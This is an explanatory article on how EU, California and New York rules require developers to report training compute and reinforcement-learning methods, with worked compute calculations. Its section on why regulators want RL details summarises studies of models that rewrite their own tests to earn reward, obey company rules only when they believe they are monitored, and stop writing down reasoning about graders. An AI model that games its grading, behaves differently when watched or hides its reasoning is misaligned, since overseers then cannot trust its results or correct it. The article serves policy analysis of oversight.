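# Legal reporting requirements covering AI training compute and training methods

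## What a regulator would need to know about reinforcement learning

Reporting requirements for AI training legally oblige developers to tell a government or the public how they built a model. The main ones now in law are the European Union's AI Act, with its accompanying voluntary Code of Practice, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. The United States federal government has also issued an executive order and proposed a rule of this kind, but neither binds anyone today. Lawmakers based most of these rules on the amount of computation used to train a model. That measure is poorly suited to reinforcement learning, a stage of training on which developers increasingly rely. A regulator would also need to know which tasks the model practised on and what earned it a high score.

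### From pretraining to reinforcement learning

A developer trains a large language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a very large body of text or other data, which gives it most of its general knowledge. Everything after that is post-training, which can include fine-tuning on examples and reinforcement learning (RL). In fine-tuning on examples, the developer shows the model good answers and adjusts it to imitate them. In RL, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. One complete attempt is called a rollout, and its score is the reward. Because nobody has to show the model how to get a high score, it can find solutions that no person wrote down, including some that nobody wanted.

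*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a small experiment, gave models an arithmetic puzzle in which they must combine some numbers, using each exactly once, to reach a target. If the numbers are 3, 5 and 7 and the target is 22, the right answer is 3 × 5 + 7. The model receives two computer files, one with the problem and a blank for the answer, the other with a test that checks the answer. The reward is 1 if the test passes and 0 otherwise. But the model can edit both files. It can fill in the blank with the right answer, change the target to 15 and write 3 + 5 + 7, or rewrite the test so that anything passes. Each of these earns a reward of 1, and training strengthens whichever one the model tried.

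Researchers call the dishonest routes reward hacking. Khalifa and colleagues counted them by checking each answer against the original puzzle, and kept the results out of training. Only two of eight off-the-shelf models learned to cheat from RL alone, while the others got better at the puzzles. The researchers then took models that had not learned to cheat and, before RL, fine-tuned them on about 15,600 worked examples, about 1.2 percent of which happened to contain cheating. Two of those models then cheated 80 to 90 percent of the time during RL, while another, Llama 3.1 8B, still hardly cheated.

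Other experiments have also had mixed results. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes many RL runs in which models learned to cheat very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for loopholes. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, by contrast, found that models often learned to exploit flaws deliberately built into four games. A loophole in the grading therefore does not guarantee cheating, but when one exists, a developer who watches only the pass rate cannot tell whether a model is cheating.

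### Why some researchers want this information

The argument for telling regulators about RL starts with how outcome-based RL assigns rewards. It scores only the end result, so a model that satisfies the grader by other means earns the same reward as one that does the task. A job that runs for hours across thousands of files offers far more ways to cheat than a five-line puzzle, and the cheating is less likely to be noticed. Some researchers therefore expect heavy RL on long tasks to make models more likely to game their grading. They worry more about scheming, in which a model pursues hidden goals while appearing to comply, and behaves differently when it believes no one is checking. A scheming model could get the same test results as a trustworthy one, so a regulator who suspected scheming would need other evidence. The record of how the developer trained the model is one of the few other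 sources available.

The best recent evidence on this side comes from OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took snapshots from an RL run of OpenAI's o3 model, before any safety training. They made two copies of each snapshot and trained both on invented documents. One copy's documents say that the grader prefers a certain coding style and OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite; the other copy's documents reverse these preferences. If the first copy then uses the style in, say, 80 percent of its programs and the second in 30 percent, the 50-point gap measures how strongly the model favors the grader's preference over the leadership's. That gap tended to widen from the early snapshots to the late ones, while gaps stayed small when the documents set two authorities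 other than the grader against each other. In a further test, where finishing the task required breaking a promise, the late snapshot's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded, and the early one's much less. The researchers expect this reward-seeking to grow as companies scale up RL. However, this is one run at one company, and sensitivity to a grader falls well short of a hidden plan.

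Researchers disagree about whether RL leads to scheming. Rohin Shah, who heads work on the alignment and safety of advanced AI at Google DeepMind, expressed scepticism in an 80,000 Hours podcast interview released in June 2026, speaking for himself. Shah argued that developers run RL on tasks that last "a week or a month at most", so the natural prediction is that a model will seek whatever reward it can get within that time. Seizing power would help a model only if it had much longer-term ambitions. Shah considers it plausible enough to work on that short-term deception might generalise into such ambitions, but does not consider it the default outcome.

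Both sides expect RL to produce models that pursue their reward. They disagree about whether that tendency would extend from week-long tasks to goals years ahead. The answer depends partly on how long the training tasks are, which outsiders mostly don't know. That information is useful to sceptics too, because Shah's argument would lose one of its main supports if a developer moved to year-long tasks.

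### The five questions

A regulator can test any reporting rule by asking whether it would bring in answers to these:

1. How much computation did the developer use to train the model in total?
2. How much of it went into RL?
3. What kinds of tasks did the model practise on in RL, and how long were they?
4. What did the developer reward, and who or what did the grading?
5. Did the developer reward or penalise the model's written reasoning itself?

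Total training compute, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), is a rough guide to what a model can do. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) consider it the best proxy available before release, partly because a developer can estimate it before training starts and outsiders can check it against the hardware. A regulator would learn from the total whether a model is among the largest, but not how the developer divided the computation between training stages.

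The amount of RL, or RL scale, fills part of that gap, whether the developer reports it as compute, as rollouts or as a share of total training. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek spent about 20 percent of its R1 model's compute on post-training, and they take this as a sign that the balance may be shifting away from pretraining. Developers increasingly look to post-training for gains in capability, according to *AI Safety Report 2026*, a heise online article about the international scientific report of that name. A regulator that had this figure for several generations of models could see whether a developer was relying more on RL, and could ask for closer testing of models where the share had jumped.

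But the same amount of RL can involve very different training. Roughly the same compute could produce a million rollouts of a thousand words each or a thousand rollouts of a million words each, and Shah's argument implies that the long ones would be more concerning. The kind of task also matters. Khalifa and colleagues point out that a mathematics problem with a known answer leaves a model almost no way to score without solving it. In a coding task, a model that can edit the tests can pass them without solving the problem. A regulator who knew the mix of tasks would know where to look for cheating.

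Reward design covers what the developer scores, who or what does the scoring, and which behaviour raises or lowers the score. The grader may be a test program, a person or another AI model, and each has its own blind spots. A regulator could use a good description to work out what a model might have learned to exploit. But a truthful description can still look harmless, as Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026) showed in *Training Natural Schemers*. They first gave an openly available model, Kimi K2.6, several innocuous traits, including a drive to help as many people as possible over time and knowledge of how oversight works. Then they ran RL with a reward for good work and for following a company rule, such as steering customers towards the more expensive plan. Every scored rollout contained signs that someone was monitoring it, so a model that always obeyed and a model that obeyed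 only when watched received the same reward.

Before RL, the model followed the rule 1 to 18 percentage points more often when monitored than when not, depending on the setting. After RL, the gap was 43 to 95 points. A comparison model without the implanted traits showed no such gap in two of the three settings after the same RL, and the researchers conclude that RL alone did not cause it. Besides the scoring rule, a regulator in this case would have needed to know that all the grading took place under visible monitoring and what the developer had taught the model beforehand.

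Many recent models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers read that text, often with the help of another model, to catch bad behaviour early. If a developer also penalises the model for reasoning that mentions cheating, the model may stop mentioning it and go on cheating. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, by Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya, gave a similar warning on OpenAI's alignment blog in March 2026. It examined how often o3 reasoned about the way its tasks were graded or overseen. In one test, which pushes the model to falsify safety logs, such reasoning appeared in 54.9 percent of attempts late in the RL that built its capabilities and in 2.7 percent for the released model. Misbehaviour also fell, from 95.2 percent to 0.7 percent. Either the model had come to behave well for good reasons or it had learned not to write down its reasoning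 about the grader, and the researchers could not yet say which. A regulator who knew that the written reasoning had never been rewarded or penalised would have better grounds for believing the first explanation.

### Four ways the information can travel

A rule can concern exactly the right fact and still leave a regulator in the dark, depending on where the fact has to go.

The RAISE Act requires all developers of frontier models to publish transparency reports, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Anyone, including competitors, can read and compare these reports, which gives developers a reason to keep them general. Shah raised a related objection in the same interview, that a company's methods are more likely to leak the more widely it shares them. Shah would rather give outside auditors enough access to study a company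 in detail and let them publish a redacted report.

Other rules require developers to send information to a regulator unprompted. New York requires them to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and Bot Mutiny notes that these reports are exempt from the state's public-records law. In the EU, developers must notify the Commission when a model passes the compute threshold for the most capable class, and signatories of the Code of Practice also send a safety report when they release such a model.

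A developer may instead have to keep the information on file and hand it over only if a regulator asks. The EU AI Act's *Annex XI* lists technical documentation of this kind, including training methods, "what the model is designed to optimise for" and the computational resources used.

Sometimes information about reinforcement learning is needed only to determine whether a law applies. California and New York define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for reinforcement learning. A developer has to calculate this total to find out whether the law covers its model, but the definition does not itself require the developer to report the total or disclose its use of reinforcement learning.

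### Where the rules stood on 6 December 2026

- **EU AI Act:** in force. The duties on providers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these providers, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, as reported by Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.
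- **EU Code of Practice:** available since July 2025. Developers choose whether to sign it.
- **California's SB 53:** in effect since January 2026, as Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) notes.
- **New York's RAISE Act:** enacted but not yet in effect. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, and large frontier developers must register with the state by that date, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).
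- **Illinois's SB 315:** also enacted, and due to start in 2027. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with the California and New York laws as a measure on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.
- **United States federal rules:** no general duty to report on training is in force. President Trump revoked the executive order of October 2023 in January 2025, the Commerce Department never made its proposed rule of September 2024 final, and Congress has not passed any of the bills of 2026.

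## How training compute is counted, and why one total cannot show the RL share

The EU, California and New York base their thresholds on total training compute. Developers have to estimate that total, and the estimate depends on which operations they include. RL complicates the count because a model must generate rollouts before it can learn from them, and both steps use computation.

### Two ways to estimate the total

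In the annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the Commission describes two methods. The hardware-based method multiplies four numbers:

C = N × L × H × U

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of chips, L is how long they ran in seconds, and H is their peak speed in FLOP per second. U is utilisation, the fraction of that speed the chips reached. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for earlier calculations to finish, and Erben and colleagues put utilisation in language model training at 20 to 60 percent. In one of the Commission's examples, a model took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. With a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second and utilisation of 50 percent, the Commission calculates 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

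The parameter-based method starts from the model instead:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Training a model takes about 6 × P × D operations, where P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (the short pieces of text it trains on). For each token, the model performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter to produce an output, so this "forward pass" takes about 2P operations. The "backward pass", which calculates how to adjust each parameter, takes about twice as many, or 4P. Generating text needs no backward pass, so it takes about 2P operations per token. For models that use only part of their network for each token, P should include only the active parameters.

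The formula ignores some details, such as the extra work of handling long texts, but they usually make little difference. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues got 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP from the simple formula and 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation. The gap between the two counting methods is larger, averaging a factor of about 1.4 across 23 pairs of estimates. The Commission accepts any method, provided the developer judges its estimate accurate to within 30 percent.

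The hardware-based method counts all the computation the chips performed, whatever the training technique, so it cannot show how much was used for RL. With the parameter-based method, a developer calculates the compute for each stage separately and adds the results, so the RL share is less likely to be hidden. Erben and colleagues mainly recommend the hardware-based method for regulation because it is simpler and reveals less about how a company trains its models.

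### What reinforcement learning adds to the count

In pretraining, the text usually exists already, so the developer uses compute only to train on it, at 6P per token. In RL, the model first generates the text at 2P per token and then trains on it at 6P, for a total of 8P. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) uses this total. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) uses 10P because its training method also runs every rollout through a reference model, a fixed model that the developer compares with the one in training. Both figures are correct for their set-ups, so a developer who reports RL compute needs to explain which operations the figure includes.

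Generation takes even more compute if the developer discards some rollouts. Suppose a model generates four equally long rollouts for every one it trains on. For each token that reaches training, generation takes 8P and training takes 6P, so more than half of the RL compute goes to generation.

An extreme case is AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself and searched through many possible continuations before each move. According to Erben and colleagues, producing one move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, while training on that move took about 10^11. A rule that counted only the training step would have missed more than 99 percent of the computation.

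The imbalance is much smaller in ordinary RL on language models, but generation still uses a large share of the compute. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) reports that RL took about 1.4 million chip-hours in a complete training pipeline, or 17 percent of the total, not counting data generated in advance. For the reasoning models in that pipeline, generating rollouts dominated both the chip-hours and the energy used in RL. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, found that generation can take most of the time in an RL step, and that its share grows as outputs get longer. If developers move to longer tasks, a rule that leaves out generation will miss more of the compute used in RL.

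### Which computation the Commission counts

Under recital 111 of the AI Act, the total should include compute used for activities intended to improve a model's capabilities before deployment, such as pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The European Commission derives from this a general rule that developers should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. It also addresses particular cases but does not mention RL rollouts by name.

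| Computation | Must the developer count it towards the 10^25 threshold? |
|---|---|
| Pretraining and fine-tuning | Yes |
| Training on RL rollouts | Yes, because it updates the model's parameters |
| Generating RL rollouts | Not named, but the general rule appears to cover it |
| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
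| Training a reward model (a separate model that scores rollouts) | No |
| Running a reward model | Not named |
| Training a "parent" model whose outputs teach this one | No |
| Exploratory research and failed synthetic data experiments | No |
| Evaluations and red-teaming that serve only to test the model | No |

The rule on synthetic data is the best guide to counting rollouts. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the Commission wants it to count the computation for all 100, since it had to generate all of them to find the best 10. Rollouts are also text that a model generates in private, and developers often discard many of them, so it would be odd not to count the computation for all rollouts too.

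For models outside the systemic-risk class, the Commission defines training compute more narrowly, as compute "directly contributing to parameter updates". A developer could argue that this excludes rollouts, since generating one does not itself update any parameters. But the broader definition applies to the systemic-risk threshold.

Erben and colleagues would explicitly count RL rollouts, because they include any computation that updates the model or creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state. They would exclude compute used to generate synthetic data that other developers could reuse, although they acknowledge that recital 111 supports counting it.

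The Commission exempts the compute used to train reward models but does not address the compute used to run them, which could be large if a big language model grades every rollout. The general rule suggests that developers should count it, because the scores help improve the model. Compute from an abandoned RL run presumably does not count if the developer keeps only what its staff learned, but it should count if the developer continues training from the resulting model, because the run then contributed to the final model.

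These are interpretations of non-binding guidelines. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, although the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines. The Commission has promised to review them as technology changes, but there is no sign that it has revised them yet, and its publication page still listed the original documents in late August 2026. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's update, dates the guidelines to April and July 2026, which looks like a mistake because it describes the same 10^23 threshold as the July 2025 text. The EU amended the AI Act itself in 2026, mostly to change the rules for high-risk AI systems. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the Commission has not yet requested formal technical standards for general-purpose models, so developers have no such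 standard for counting compute.

### The EU thresholds and the duty to notify

The Commission uses 10^23 FLOP as a rough test for whether a model counts as a general-purpose AI model. A model normally qualifies if it exceeds that figure and can generate language, or turn text into images or video. A model that can do only one narrow task, such as transcribing speech, does not qualify however much compute went into it. The consultation draft had proposed 10^22 FLOP, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two versions.

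The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, which brings duties to assess and reduce that risk. The Commission can change this threshold. Erben and colleagues suggested raising it to 10^26 because they expected the current one to capture too many models that were no longer at the frontier.

Under a separate rule, a company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of a new model, with its own duties, if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the cutoff is instead a third of the relevant threshold, about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for any other. The Commission acknowledged in 2025 that few modifications were that large. A company could exceed the cutoff by, for example, doing heavy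 RL on an openly available model.

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the 10^25 threshold, or of learning that it will. The Commission expects developers to estimate training compute before the main pretraining run starts, because they have to reserve the chips in advance. A notification can therefore arrive before any RL starts, when the RL part of the estimate is based only on plans.

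Developers whose first estimate falls below the threshold must keep monitoring the total, even after release, because the Commission treats all of a developer's later work on a model as part of the same model. If pretraining takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP and RL later adds 2 × 10^24, the total passes the threshold and the developer must notify the Commission.

The European Commission asks for two things in particular in the notification:

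- the estimated compute in FLOP, to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25
- a description of how the developer estimated it, including any approximations

Developers submit this through a secure platform called EU SEND, according to the European Commission's web page about the guidelines, *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The description of the method might mention RL, and a developer using the parameter-based method might list each stage. But the Commission does not ask developers to split the total. The form in the Code of Practice, which has its own entry for training compute, does not call for a split either.

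A developer has a reason to provide more information only when it uses the notification to argue that its model does not belong in the systemic-risk class despite exceeding the threshold. The Commission then strongly advises it to include other facts that bear on the model's capabilities, such as the number of training examples and the training techniques.

### The California and New York definition

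California and New York set their threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's, and the definition explicitly counts RL toward the total. The natural reading is that generating rollouts also counts, since RL requires them. A developer that has used 9 × 10^25 operations on pretraining will exceed the threshold once RL and other post-training add more than 10^25.

The definition only determines who is covered, so a regulator who learns that a model exceeds the compute threshold still cannot tell whether RL made up 1 percent of the total or half.

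### Two models with the same total

Two invented models each have 10^11 (100 billion) active parameters. Their developers train on every rollout they generate, so each RL token takes 8P FLOP. Model B gets more pretraining than Model A and a tenth as much RL.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining tokens | 4 × 10^13 | 5.2 × 10^13 |
| Pretraining compute (6P per token) | 2.4 × 10^25 | 3.12 × 10^25 |
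| RL tokens | 10^13 | 10^12 |
| Generating rollouts (2P per token) | 2 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^23 |
| Training on rollouts (6P per token) | 6 × 10^24 | 6 × 10^23 |
| **Total** | **3.2 × 10^25** | **3.2 × 10^25** |
| **RL share** | **25%** | **2.5%** |
| Total without rollout generation | 3.0 × 10^25 | 3.18 × 10^25 |
| RL share without rollout generation | 20% | 1.9% |

Both developers would have to notify the Commission and would report 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Both models would fall well below the California and New York threshold.

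If the developers left out rollout generation, Model A's total would fall by about 6 percent and Model B's by less than 1 percent. Model A would then have the smaller total, despite having ten times as much RL. In general, the more RL a model has had, the more leaving out generation reduces its total.

A regulator could not reliably work out the RL share by subtraction, even if it also knew the number of parameters and pretraining tokens. It could calculate the pretraining compute, subtract that from the total and treat the remainder as RL, assuming there was no other significant post-training. But the Commission's 30% margin of error, while reasonable for deciding whether a model is above or below a threshold, is far too wide for this calculation. On a total of 3.2 × 10^25, the margin is 9.6 × 10^24, which is more than all of Model A's RL compute. Model B's RL compute is smaller than the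 smallest step that a figure with two significant digits can show.

Under the one-third rule, whether a company has a provider's duties can depend on which compute it counts. Suppose one company pretrained and released Model A, and another then did all the RL. Counting generation and training, the second company used 8 × 10^24 FLOP, exactly a third of the original 2.4 × 10^25. The rule requires more than a third, so the company does not have a provider's duties. Without generation, its share is a quarter. If the count includes a reference model as well as generation and training, at 10P per token, its share is about 42 percent, so it has a provider's duties.

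The example is invented, but the range is realistic. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) puts the RL compute for DeepSeek's R1-Zero at 3.75 percent of its pretraining compute. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate of about 20 percent for the related R1 model, but that estimate covers all post-training, so the two figures are not directly comparable. They still show how little outsiders can determine, even about a company that publishes more than most. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* also reports that OpenAI's RL compute grew more than tenfold between o1 and o3. A regulator who saw only totals could miss a change like this, which is the difference between Model B and Model A.

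### Reporting RL as a separate figure

Developers can already break the total down by training stage. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a family of language models, applies the Commission's hardware-based method to each stage separately. Its developers estimated utilisation at 85 percent for continued pretraining, 35 percent for the first RL stage and 56 percent for the second. They also counted the 32 chips that ran a judge model to score rollouts during each RL stage, and so answered in practice a question the Commission left open.

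Those utilisation figures matter for reporting rules because a chip-hour of RL may involve far fewer operations than a chip-hour of pretraining. In the pipeline where RL used 17 percent of the chip-hours, RL would have made up only about 8 percent of the FLOP if it had run at 35 percent utilisation and everything else at 85 percent. A regulator that asked for "the RL share" without specifying a unit could be told either 17 or 8 percent.

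The Thomson estimates are also much less certain for RL than for continued pretraining. The developers derived them from training a smaller model. They put the first RL stage at 35 percent, plus or minus 16.5 percentage points, compared with plus or minus 1.2 points for continued pretraining. An error of that size hardly changes the total when RL is a small part of it, but it matters a great deal if the regulator wants the RL figure itself. A rule would therefore need to set a separate margin of error for RL.

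*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* recommends that developers report post-training resource use stage by stage, for environmental reasons. To spare developers some of this work, Erben and colleagues proposed that they need not track operations in detail if those operations together make up less than 20 percent of the total, unless the regulator asks. This exemption makes sense for a threshold where only large differences matter, but it would leave Model B's RL out of the detailed record, along with the early stages of a shift from Model B's kind of training to Model A's.

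Even a separate RL figure leaves out some of what determines the result. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026), which studied RL for the reasoning and feedback parts of robot systems, points out that developers can use the same compute to generate many varied rollouts or to train repeatedly on a few, and that the resulting models may behave differently. It calls reporting only the total "under-specified" and divides RL compute between generating rollouts, updating the model and evaluating rewards. A developer that uses the parameter-based method already has to calculate at least the rollout and update compute to get the total it sends to the Commission.

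## European Union: the technical documentation a developer must keep

The Commission learns a model's total training compute from a notification, but little about what the developer used it for. The AI Act also requires the developer of a general-purpose model to keep a much fuller record. The developer must write technical documentation, keep it up to date and provide it to the AI Office on request, according to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, which gives the law as of 27 July 2026. Annex XI of the Act lists the minimum contents.

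### What Annex XI covers

Section 1 of the Annex applies to general-purpose models of every size. It starts with basic facts such as the model's intended tasks, architecture, number of parameters and licence. The developer must then give "a detailed description" of the model and relevant information about its development. Three of the items in this second part could include facts about RL.

The most promising item, on the design of the training process, requires the developer to record its training methodologies and techniques, its key design choices with the rationale and assumptions behind them, and what the model is designed to optimise for. The Annex does not name RL, but RL is plainly a training technique, and it optimises for reward. However, a developer can answer at almost any level of detail. It could say that the model is designed to optimise for "helpfulness" or "human preferences",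 or it could provide a complete scoring rule.

Another item covers the type and provenance of the data, how the developer obtained, selected and cleaned it, the number of data points, and their scope and main characteristics. A third covers the computational resources used, the training time and "other relevant details related to the training". A breakdown of compute by stage could easily count as a relevant detail, but the developer is the first to decide whether it does.

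Section 2 applies only to models with systemic risk. Their developers must also describe in detail, where applicable, the measures they put in place for adversarial testing and for "model adaptations, including alignment and fine-tuning". This clumsy wording can be read broadly or narrowly. Under the broad reading, a developer that uses RL to turn a pretrained model into a coding agent must describe how it did so, because that is a model adaptation. The narrow reading treats the item as being about safety work, like the adversarial testing listed beside it, so it covers only training meant to make the model behave well. The broad reading seems better, because developers use fine-tuning to add skills as well as to improve behaviour, and the item doesn't limit fine-tuning to safety work.

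### The Model Documentation Form

The European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) turns Section 1 into a form. Signatories commit to having all the information in the form on record when they release a model, although they may use their own layout. They must update this record when something relevant changes and keep the old versions until ten years after release. If a developer did more RL on a released model, the successive versions could therefore show what changed.

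The chapter leaves Section 2 of the Annex to the Code's separate chapter on safety and security, so the form has no box for model adaptations. These are the boxes in the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* that matter most for RL:

| Box | What the AI Office can obtain | What national authorities can obtain |
|---|---|---|
| Design of the training process | Stages, techniques, key choices and what the model is designed to optimise for (400 words recommended) | The same |
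| Decision rationale | How and why the developer made its key design choices (200 words recommended) | The same |
| How data was obtained and selected | Methods, including those for annotating data and generating synthetic data (300 words recommended) | The same |
| Scope and main characteristics of the data | A general description (200 words recommended) | The same |
| Number of data points | At least two significant figures | At least one significant figure |
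| Training time | Days elapsed and hardware days, to at least one significant figure | A range, such as 3 to 6 months |
| Training compute | One total, to at least two significant figures | The order of magnitude |

Companies that build products on the model are not entitled to any of these boxes. They receive other boxes, including those covering the types and provenance of the training data and how the developer processed it.

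The box on the training process comes with a sample answer of fewer than 80 words, describing a model that first learns to predict the next word and then goes through post-training "on a dataset of human preferences for 10 epochs" (ten passes over the data). The sample doesn't mention tasks, test programs or long rollouts, so it gives no guidance on how much detail to include for a developer that had spent a quarter of its compute on coding tasks. Anthropic's public notice about model training describes RL similarly, with human reviewers judging several responses for qualities such as helpfulness and accuracy.

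The form has no field for the compute used in each training stage. The developer must explain how it measured total compute and could list the stages in that explanation, but doesn't have to. It must also describe which period it measured as training time, and it seems free to choose that period.

An expert at the AI Office would struggle to work out the RL share by comparing boxes on the form. Chip-days offer one clue, because RL tends to run at lower utilisation and so takes more of them. Suppose the developers of the invented Models A and B, with RL shares of 25 and 2.5 percent, used H100 chips at 40 percent utilisation in pretraining and 20 percent in RL. Model A would take about 1.17 million chip-days and Model B about 0.96 million, but the form accepts one significant figure, and both round to 1 × 10^6. Subtracting an estimate of pretraining compute is also unreliable, and it is harder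 because the form records a model's total number of parameters instead of the active ones.

The Commission could fix this without a new law, because Article 53 empowers it to adopt delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation, that set out how developers must measure compute. It can also amend Annex XI under that article as technology develops. The form was drafted on the basis that no measurement act exists, so developers have to describe their own method.

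### Two entries for Model A

Here is a minimal answer that the developer of Model A might write in the box on the training process:

> We pretrained the model on a large corpus of text and code to predict the next token. We then post-trained it, using reinforcement learning, to make it more helpful, capable and safe.

And here is a full one, with invented details that fit Model A's 10^13 RL tokens:

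> We trained the model in two stages. In pretraining, it learned to predict the next token in 4.0 × 10^13 tokens of text and code, which took 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Reinforcement learning took 8.0 × 10^24 FLOP, of which 2.0 × 10^24 was used to generate rollouts, and covered three kinds of task. The first was software tasks, with 10^8 rollouts averaging 60,000 tokens, the longest 500,000. The model edited a copy of a real code repository and scored 1 if hidden tests passed, otherwise 0. It lost 0.5 if a monitoring model detected it tampering with the visible tests. The second was mathematics and science questions, with 3 × 10^8 rollouts averaging 10,000 tokens. The model scored 1 if its final answer matched ours, otherwise 0. The third was conversations, with 5 × 10^8 rollouts averaging 2,000 tokens. One model, trained on human comparisons, scored helpfulness, and another scored compliance with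 our written rules. We gave graders the model's actions and answers but not its written reasoning, except that in conversations we penalised reasoning in a different language from the user's.

The full entry answers all five questions in fewer than 200 words, less than half the recommended length, so a developer can't attribute a minimal entry to lack of space.

### Would the minimal entry comply?

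The developer would have a reasonable case. The form requires only "a general description" of the main stages, and the word counts are recommendations. The minimal entry covers both stages and names RL. The official sample is longer but not much more informative. Annex XI requires information "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model", and the training-process item only "as applicable", so the developer could argue that the law lets it decide how much detail to give.

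Those two qualifications help the developer less than they seem to. If the right amount of detail depends on size and risk, Model A should have some of the most detailed documentation, because it is more than three times over the systemic-risk threshold. A small company with a modest translation model could rely on that qualification far more convincingly. "As applicable" most naturally excuses a developer from describing something its model doesn't have. Model A was trained with RL that optimised for something, so the phrase probably doesn't excuse its developer from describing what that was.

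The official sample also suggests that the minimal entry is inadequate. The sample is short, but it identifies next-word prediction as the objective of the first stage and human preferences as the objective of the second. The minimal entry identifies the objective for pretraining but not for RL. Its phrase "more helpful, capable and safe" describes the result the developer hoped for, whereas the model was rewarded for passing tests, matching answers and scoring well with a model trained on human comparisons. In the puzzle experiment *Countdown-Code*, some models learned to rewrite their own test, which shows how much the behavior that earns reward can differ from what the developer wanted.

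The minimal entry therefore probably falls short of Annex XI, but the developer could fix it by adding one sentence: "Automated tests scored its coding tasks, reference answers scored mathematics, and a model trained on human preferences scored conversations." That version would be hard to fault under the form, yet it would still omit the RL compute, the task lengths, any penalty for tampering and any information about written reasoning. The developer might have to disclose more in the box for decision rationale, since putting a quarter of all compute into RL is surely a key design choice, but it could explain why it used RL without giving the fraction.

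The form's "general description" is in some tension with the Annex's "detailed description". The Transparency chapter acknowledges that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act, so the AI Office could in principle find that an entry satisfies the form but lacks the detail the Act requires. In practice, signatories have some protection because the European Commission has said in its guidelines that it will focus on whether they follow the Code.

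### Who can see the file, and when

A developer doesn't send the completed form to anyone when it releases a model. The AI Office has to request the information, stating its legal basis and purpose, and may ask only for items strictly necessary for its task. National authorities make their requests through the AI Office, typically when checking a high-risk product that one company has built on another's model. Signatories also commit to providing "any additional information" that the AI Office needs for its tasks, so the Office can ask for more than the form covers. Article 91 gives it the formal power to request information.

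This arrangement suits investigations better than routine monitoring. An official who suspects that a particular model learned to cheat on coding tasks has a clear reason to ask for the training description. To find out whether RL is growing across the industry, officials would have to request the same boxes from every developer and justify each request.

Confidentiality rules cover everything the developer hands over, including trade secrets. According to the introductory note in the European Commission's *Transparency Chapter*, the recipients must also take adequate cybersecurity measures to protect it. Because the Act has a specific rule protecting trade secrets in the documentation, a developer cannot easily argue for leaving them out. The Code encourages signatories to consider publishing some of the documentation.

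Companies that build on a model can request information beyond the items designated for them if they need it to understand the model's capabilities and limitations. Signatories should normally answer within 14 days, subject to the protection of trade secrets. For example, a company making a coding assistant might ask whether the model could edit its own tests during RL. The answer would help the company judge whether it can trust the assistant's reports that tests pass.

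### Do RL tasks count as data?

Some parts of an RL task are easier to classify as data than others. The prompt clearly counts, because it is ordinary text or images. Rollouts also count on the natural reading, because the developer trains the model on them. The environment, the software in which the model acts, is harder to report in a box for the number of tokens, documents or hours of video. A regulator could argue that a grader annotates data when it scores rollouts, and the developer must describe data annotation, but many developers would think of annotation as people labelling examples.

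Model A's developer reports 5.0 × 10^13 tokens if it counts rollouts as training data and 4.0 × 10^13 if it does not. If it listed rollouts separately, the AI Office would learn the scale of RL in tokens. The form requires separate figures for training, testing and validation data, but not for different stages of training.

The only training document that every developer must publish is a summary of the content used to train the model. The European Commission requires developers to use its template for this summary. Under the *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), the summary covers data from all stages, "from pre-training to post-training". The template mentions reinforcement learning (RL) twice, placing AI feedback given through RL under synthetic data and human-generated data from RL under other sources.

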